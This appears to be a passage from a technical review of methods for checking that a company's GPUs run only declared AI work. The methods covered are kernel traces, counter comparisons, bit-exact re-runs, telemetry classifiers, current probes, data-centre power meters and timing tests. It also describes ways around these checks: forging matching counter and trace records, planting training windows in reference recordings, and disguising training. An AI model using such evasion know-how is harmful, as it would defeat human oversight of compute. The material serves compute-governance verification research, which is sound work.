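| At least 1.25 times the true size | No | A violating model fits | Missed violation |
| At most 0.75 times the true size | No | A violating model fits | Missed violation |
| At most 1.25 times the true size | Yes | No violating model fits | False alarm |

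The minimum-size test covers GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models, with data from RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100 GPUs. The maximum-size test includes attempts to make a model look smaller by splitting large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. Of its 14 cases, one has no splits, three have every layer split, and ten have one to five layers split at random. All 14 use the same layer dimensions and a batch of four, so they don't show how well the method would work on a large production model.

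Wave's code page defines false alarms and missed violations but doesn't list their rates. Rahman and Tajdari attribute 87–93% accuracy to Wave for distinguishing families of inference workload, so that figure may not apply to the size tests. Margins of 25% would be enough to tell a model with 8 billion weights from one with 70 billion, but not to enforce a precise limit.

Wave reads 24 counters per kernel, and its slowdown of 1,200–5,300% rules out continuous use. But the minimum-size test needs only one decode step. A 45-millisecond step would take 0.6 to 2.4 seconds under Wave, which a serving company could tolerate as an occasional check. The check would not detect training before or after that step.

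### Comparing counters with a trusted run

ShadowScope compares a program's counters with those from an earlier run that the operator trusts. Almusaddar and colleagues designed it to protect a GPU's operator from intruders. It works in four steps:

1. The operator runs the program under secure conditions and saves the counter readings for each kernel.
2. The program runs a small marker kernel before and after each real one. The markers use a rare type of memory operation, so they appear as spikes in one counter and show where each kernel begins and ends.
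3. When the program runs later, ShadowScope compares each section of its readings with the saved version. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match.
4. Four mismatches in a row trigger an alarm.

Comparing one kernel at a time is less sensitive to scheduling changes than comparing a whole run. The markers can also include information about a kernel's configuration so ShadowScope can select the right reference.

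Almusaddar and colleagues tested it against four attacks on a Tesla V100 and an RTX 4060:

| Attack | Average detection rate | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, which makes a kernel run the attacker's code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer, which corrupts memory through repeated access | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing the GPU by blocking parts of its memory | 100% | 4% |

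ShadowScope did worst on a sorting program with very short kernels, where it caught 87% of buffer overflows and raised false alarms in 25% of normal runs. Other programs on the same GPU also interfered with the readings: the similarity between runs of a small image-recognition network fell from 0.98 to 0.90 when another program ran alongside it.

An inspector could save reference readings for a declared serving program and look for kernels whose readings don't match. None of the attacks in the test involved hidden training, so the detection rates might not carry over. False positives would also be a problem, since a 4% rate would produce about 12 false alarms in 299 honest recordings. Real serving traffic varies, so the inspector would need references for many batch sizes and text lengths.

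The software version of ShadowScope has some overhead, but Almusaddar and colleagues don't say how much. They also designed a hardware version that compares the readings inside the chip. In simulation, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average (range 0.4–9.2%). The simulated chip was based on the GTX 480, a much older and smaller GPU than those in AI data centres, so the overhead on a current chip could be quite different.

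### WarpGuard: checking the path through the code

Two kernels can do similar amounts of work with different code, so matching counters don't prove that the declared code ran. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with control-flow attestation, which records a program's path through its code and checks whether the program allows that path.

WarpGuard first analyses a trusted copy of each kernel and lists the permitted jumps between blocks of instructions. It then inserts a short logging routine at the start of each block. GPU threads run in groups of 32, so when all the threads in a group take the same path, one thread records it for the group. WarpGuard also records a fingerprint of the kernel, its grid and thread-block sizes, and the place in the host program that launched it.

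In the main security test, an attack made a GPU kernel jump from one function to another that it should never have run. Both functions belonged to the approved kernel, so checking the code beforehand wouldn't have revealed the attack. WarpGuard detected the jump.

On a small Jetson Orin Nano computer, eight inference programs ran 15.5 to 120 times slower when WarpGuard recorded every block, and 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when it recorded only function entries. Most of the overhead came from the software that inserts the logging routines. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that future chips could trace control flow in hardware.

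For an inspector, the launch records may be more useful than the full path. They could show that a kernel with an innocent name contains unapproved code, or that the host launched an approved kernel from the wrong place. The prototype's fingerprint would need strengthening because it uses FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that isn't designed to resist deliberate forgery. WarpGuard also doesn't cover kernels that a program compiles while running, which torch.compile often produces.

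Even a perfect version of WarpGuard could only show that approved code ran as intended. If the inspector had mistakenly approved a training kernel as part of a serving engine, WarpGuard would accept it.

### When one driver supplies both records

The main weakness of these checks is that the counters usually reach the inspector through the same driver as the trace. ShadowScope assumes that nobody can tamper with the counters, and WarpGuard assumes that the operating system, the driver and the CUDA software are trustworthy. These assumptions are reasonable when an honest owner wants to detect an intruder, but a data-centre owner under inspection may control all of that software.

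Such an owner could use the consistency equations to forge matching records. If it deleted a backward pass from the trace, it could calculate the pass's operations, bytes and running time and subtract them from the counter readings to make the two records agree perfectly. Without a protected reading path, agreement between the trace and the counters is weak evidence that the trace is genuine if the owner is willing to falsify both.

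A mismatch still shows that at least one record is wrong or incomplete. The checks are stronger against someone who can edit the trace but not the counters, such as a cloud customer who doesn't control the driver.

Monfared and colleagues propose measurements that don't rely on the chip maker's counters or on trusted firmware. The inspector can run test calculations on the GPU and use their timing and memory behaviour to estimate how busy it is. This could help check declared idle time, but the results are statistical signals of activity, so they can't replace an exact count of operations or identify the missing kernels.

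### Re-running declared work

An inspector can also avoid relying on the company's driver by repeating a sample of the declared work on a trusted machine. But the same model can give slightly different numbers on different systems, so a small mismatch might not mean that the company lied.

These differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds up thousands of products, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the matrix shapes.

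*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an inspector can reproduce the rounding exactly by using the same settings as the company. The company has to declare its GPU model, software versions, number format, how it divides the AI model among GPUs, and the batch size for each pass. The inspector then runs the recorded prompt and answer through the AI model and compares the resulting token probabilities with the company's, bit by bit. Using the recorded answer prevents random token choices from producing a different answer in the second run.

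Cankaya tested unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library, usually with 10,000-token sequences. With the settings fixed, repeated runs gave identical results, even on separate A100 cards from two cloud companies. The exception was a kernel, used for some compressed models, that adds numbers in whatever order its threads finish. Switching to another kernel solved the problem.

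The inspector may not need the same GPU. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates GPU rounding on an ordinary processor and used it to predict the results of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on several NVIDIA chips. Most of the tests covered individual parts of the model, but one covered a complete forward pass.

An exact match makes it harder for a company to serve with a faster kernel than it declared and use the saved time for training. A different kernel would often add numbers in another order and change the result. The check is less reliable for detecting extra conversations in a batch. Batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting prefill.

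The company also shouldn't be able to choose or alter the sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing network taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute cryptographic fingerprints of the traffic, and an auditor can later require the company to produce the matching original inputs and outputs for checks at a facility that keeps the data private. This evidence wouldn't depend on the GPU driver.

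A successful re-run shows that the recorded output is consistent with the declared work, but it doesn't rule out other work on the GPU. Timing can help the inspector check for other work. If a decode step takes 40 milliseconds on the inspector's matching machine but the company's steps start every 60 milliseconds, a third of the company's GPU time is unexplained. The GPU might have been waiting for the host or for new requests, so the inspector would need independent evidence of whether it was idle.

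## Comparing traces with coarse telemetry and power measurements

A power meter can provide independent evidence of whether a GPU was idle, because an inspector can attach it without using the company's software. Power readings and coarse telemetry contain no kernel names or matrix shapes, but researchers have tested how well these data distinguish training, including disguised training, from other work.

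### Telling training from serving without kernels

Rahman and Tajdari read nine values once a second through NVML: GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the host. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

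The software cuts the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features from each, such as how much the power varies and whether it repeats. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classifies each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, and almost as often with five-second windows.

Changes over time matter more than averages for telling training from serving. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 non-training setups on an H100, and 101 of them did about as many operations per byte of memory traffic as training does. Some prefill setups matched training's ratio almost exactly.

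The classifier mistook about 3% of the non-training windows for training. A GPU produces 2,880 half-minute windows a day, so at that rate a GPU that did no training would cause about 88 false alarms a day. These would probably cluster in a few programs that resemble training. The collection didn't include a server with many simultaneous users, so the rate in a busy data centre could be quite different.

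*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* uses a sensor outside the chip. The researchers clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cable of one H200. They took about 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time, while the GPU trained or ran one of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, or did one of 25 other tasks. A random forest distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

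An inspector may not need such a fast instrument, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second. But the test used only prefill-style passes for inference and did not cover decode. It was still demanding in one way, because prefill is the part of serving that most resembles training.

### Detection rates under disguise

Both teams then disguised training as other work. The table shows how much of it their detectors caught when fitted to examples of other disguises but not the one being tested.

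| Sensor | Type of disguised training | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Telemetry | One GPU, evader without a copy of the detector | 59–100%, average 94% |
| Telemetry | Low-rank fine-tuning, evader with a copy of an earlier detector | 43% |
| Current probe | Three disguises of full training | At least 99% |
| Current probe | Low-rank fine-tuning | 48–88% |

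Low-rank fine-tuning is the hardest to catch because its updates are so short. The probe study therefore added a test that looks for a single optimizer update. An update mostly waits for memory, so the current fluctuates less than during the matrix multiplications around it. The test measures the depth of this dip:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median of the whole recording)

If the signal is usually at 10 units and falls to 3.2 for 20 milliseconds, the depth is 0.68, about the median for the disguised low-rank runs. The test flags dips deeper than a threshold of 0.32 to 0.47, depending on the version of the detector. It also requires most of the signal in the dip to be at low frequencies, because an idle GPU has a different pattern. The test raised detection of disguised low-rank fine-tuning to at least 98%, but added some false alarms on recordings that weren't used to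 set the threshold.

These results don't show that a current probe is better than telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases came from an evader who could study a detector, while the probe study doesn't describe an evader who adapted to its methods. The probe results also come from only one GPU. On the other hand, the disguises in that study cut training speed by 28–69%.

Neither result necessarily applies to the largest developers. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and their disguises were ordinary PyTorch programs. They didn't test disguises that use custom kernels, which a leading AI company could easily write.

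### A detector that knows only the declared work

Both of these detectors learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead tries a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how a company might disguise undeclared work.

The test used a current probe on one H200 and a small model with 168 million weights. The detector was trained on recordings of decode, prefill and idle time, and a second set of recordings determined the threshold for flagging a five-second window as unusual. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows were flagged.

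The detector flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those from five held-out groups of disguises. Over a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server is still very uncertain.

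An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The detector was also in alarm almost all the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it flagged a program that carried out the steps of training but discarded every update.

The method depends heavily on its reference recordings. If the inspector forgets to record idle time, the detector raises an alarm whenever the GPU is idle, so the mistake is obvious. Other errors cause no false alarms, so they are harder to notice. In one test, the recordings used to train the detector lacked idle time, but those used to set its threshold included it. The threshold ended up so high that the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

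A company could cause a silent failure deliberately by training while the inspector makes the reference recordings. In one case, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold hid a run completely. The inspector therefore has to supervise the recording closely and later test the detector on known training. This test can miss the problem, because the corrupted detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The known training therefore has to resemble the hidden training the inspector is worried about.

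Recording once isn't enough either. With a short reference recorded on a single day, the method flagged 29% of the same decode work on other days. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record each kind of work, and the study didn't test how well the method works when there are many kinds.

The study also found that detectors trained on one study's data can fail on another's. It rebuilt the earlier probe study's two classifiers from their published data and ran them on the new recordings. The classifier trained on examples of disguised training labeled every window of declared prefill as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden runs. The two studies processed their signals somewhat differently, which may explain part of this, but an inspector should still test any detector on the company's own serving work before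 relying on it.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every GPU operation uses energy, so total energy seems like a good measure of how much work a GPU did. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much computation a company could hide from a power meter that hasn't been tampered with if the inspector knows that the declared work ran.

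Energy per operation varies with the number format, the data, the clock speed and how far the data has to travel. On an A100, 16-bit matrix multiplications used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The inspector has to accept any reading that the declared work could explain at the higher figure. If the work actually used less, the rest of the energy could have powered something else:

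hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues express the result as β, the hidden operations divided by the most 16-bit operations the GPU could do in the same period. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, their measurements give:

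β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The 2.14 is the uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules divided by 0.51 picojoules, the lowest energy assumed for a hidden operation. The 0.26 reflects an uncertainty of 41 watts in the power the GPU uses for things other than computation. The 2 in the second expression allows for hidden work in 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast. As declared work increases, more hidden work fits within the measurement uncertainty, but less time remains to do it. The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16.

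| β | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1.16 | Upper limit when the inspector has the power reading and knows the declared number format |
| 0.41 | Hidden work in an actual demonstration |
| 0.34 | Upper limit if the inspector can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions |
| 0.071 | The same, if each hidden operation costs at least as much as in a real language-model layer they measured |
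| 0.059 | The same, if the GPU also has the overhead of a machine in use |

In the demonstration, two jobs did the same declared work and used the same total energy, but one also did hidden work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity. The most work a company could hide from the meter is therefore between 41% and 116% of that capacity. The upper limit assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead can all use as little energy as possible at once, which may not be achievable.

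Inspectors can't yet achieve the lowest value, because comparing a re-run with the original requires the GPU's clock speed, and no deployed method can provide that independently of the owner. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the A100's own sensor, so a meter on the power feed could give different limits.

Even a limit of 0.059, applied equally to 10,000 A100s for 30 days, would leave the meter unable to rule out 4.8 × 10²³ hidden operations. That is 48 times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement would start to require monitoring. This estimate is rough because Kimpson and colleagues derived their limit for a single GPU.

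### One meter for a whole data centre

A power meter can reveal more if the inspector looks at changes over time instead of the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) try this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, with a meter outside the building's computers. All the power readings in their detection tests are simulated, because companies keep real measurements of whole data centres private and a single GPU has no communication phase to measure.

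In the simulation, training alternates about once a second between calculation at high power and communication at lower power. The detector searches five-minute recordings for this cycle and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so ordinary once-a-second monitoring wouldn't be enough.

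Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight types of disguise, all of which changed how the training job ran. Only one greatly reduced detection, and its strongest form hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of the runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment with a 30-million-weight model, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same error. It is unknown whether a large model would need as much extra computation.

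The detector finds repeating schedules, but bulk inference and groups of servers that handle only prefill can produce cycles similar to those of training. It also searches only for cycles that repeat 0.3 to 1.7 times per second. The training jobs in Tencent's case studies took 4 to 30 seconds per step, so if their main power cycle had the same length, it would be too slow for the detector to find. An inspector could search for slower cycles, but would need to analyse longer stretches of the recording at a time.

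Equipment that evens out a data centre's power use could hide the cycle too. Owners may install it to protect the electricity grid, so its presence isn't suspicious. The inspector would need a meter between that equipment and the GPUs.

### Timing tests on untrusted machines

If the inspector can't attach a meter and doesn't trust the host or the chip, they can still give the GPU test calculations and time how long it takes to return results. Monfared and colleagues tried four kinds of test on T4 and H100 GPUs. Three are puzzles that use different parts of the chip. One needs many parallel calculations, another needs a long sequence of them, and the third consists of matrix multiplications. When a language model ran at the same time, the GPU took longer to return results.

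The fourth test fills most of an H100's memory with 60 gigabytes of random data. At random moments, the inspector asks for a calculation that uses this data. The answer takes more than 350 milliseconds longer if the data has moved to the host's memory. Running a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model alongside the test pushed some of the data out of the GPU's memory, which was detectable from the delay.

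These tests can therefore show that a GPU is busy or that something large occupies its memory, but not whether the GPU is training or serving. Monfared and colleagues didn't set alarm thresholds or measure error rates. The continuous puzzles also use a lot of power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test hardly slows the GPU but takes up memory that a large model would need.

### What a trace adds

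| Record | Detail | Cost | Privacy | Who controls the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel trace | Individual kernels, sometimes with matrix shapes | 1–2% slowdown in the best continuous system | Can reveal a model's design | Usually the inspected party |
| Telemetry | Nine readings a second | Almost none | No weights, prompts or code | The inspected party, unless hardware protects the readings |
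| Current probe | Changes within milliseconds on one GPU | Equipment and physical access for each GPU | May reveal a model's design | The inspector |
| Data-centre power meter | Cycles across the whole site | One or a few meters | Little detail about any one job | The inspector |
| Timing tests | Whether the GPU is busy or its memory is full | GPU time or memory | Little detail about the work | The inspector sets the tests, but the company's machine answers |

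Of these records, only a trace can show which operations ran. Training, a physics simulation or a serving program that someone forgot to declare could each set off a power detector. With a genuine trace that includes matrix shapes, an inspector can look for the multiplications that produce weight gradients. The inspector can also use the shapes to estimate the amount of arithmetic directly, whereas power measurements can bound it only loosely.

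Coarse signals are better than traces for watching every machine all the time. Telemetry for one GPU takes up a few megabytes a day, compared with almost 10 gigabytes for Tencent's compact kernel traces. An inspector could use telemetry to choose which traces to read, though an owner who controls the software could forge both the telemetry and the traces.

An outside power meter makes GPU telemetry harder to forge. Rahman and Tajdari tested this on a desktop computer by comparing the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. For ordinary work, the plug read about 76 watts plus 0.97 times the reported GPU power, with a typical error of 38 watts. So when the GPU reported 300 watts, the plug should have read about 367 watts. Some methods of disguising the workload kept the host processor unusually busy, which added 100 watts or more at the plug but didn't appear in the GPU's telemetry.

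A current probe can reveal private information even though it sits outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* points out that researchers have used physical signals from GPUs to recover a model's design, its weights and even users' text. A company might reasonably ask the inspector to use a slower probe or keep only the detector's result. If the inspector needs the raw recording to check a trace, the two sides would have to agree on who can read it.

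### Checking a trace's update times with a current probe

A trace gives the time of each optimizer update, and a current probe may detect the same update as a dip. Nobody appears to have tested this as a check on traces, but an inspector could do it as follows:

1. Record the trace and the current for the same period on the same GPU.
2. Align the two clocks, for example with a few bursts of known heavy work at the start and end. Use the same alignment for the whole recording, so that nobody can shift individual events to make them fit.
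3. List the updates in the trace and, without looking at that list, find the dips in the current.
4. Look for updates without dips and for dips without updates.

If a company hands over a serving trace with no updates, but the probe shows a dip in current every five seconds like those updates cause, the trace may be missing a training job. If the trace shows updates but the current doesn't dip at those times, the trace may come from another machine or another day.

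Matching times are weaker evidence than they look. If a run updates its weights every five seconds and the inspector allows an error of 50 milliseconds either way, a trace from a different run with the same step length has about a 2% chance of lining up. Once one update lines up, most of the others will too, so twelve matches in a minute aren't twelve independent pieces of evidence. A longer recording helps because steps vary slightly in length, and those variations would also have to match.

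The check works best when one GPU updates many weights. An H100 needs 67 milliseconds to update 8 billion weights, which is long enough for the 20-millisecond dip test. If eight GPUs share the update equally, each needs about 8 milliseconds. With 70 billion weights spread over 1,000 GPUs, the time falls to 0.6 milliseconds, and the 20-millisecond average would probably hide the dip.

For large runs, the inspector should therefore compare the whole training cycle, because the forward pass, the backward pass and the communication pauses last much longer than the update, and the trace gives their times too. The inspector would first need reference recordings of decode on the same hardware, because decode also spends much of its time waiting for memory and could produce similar dips.
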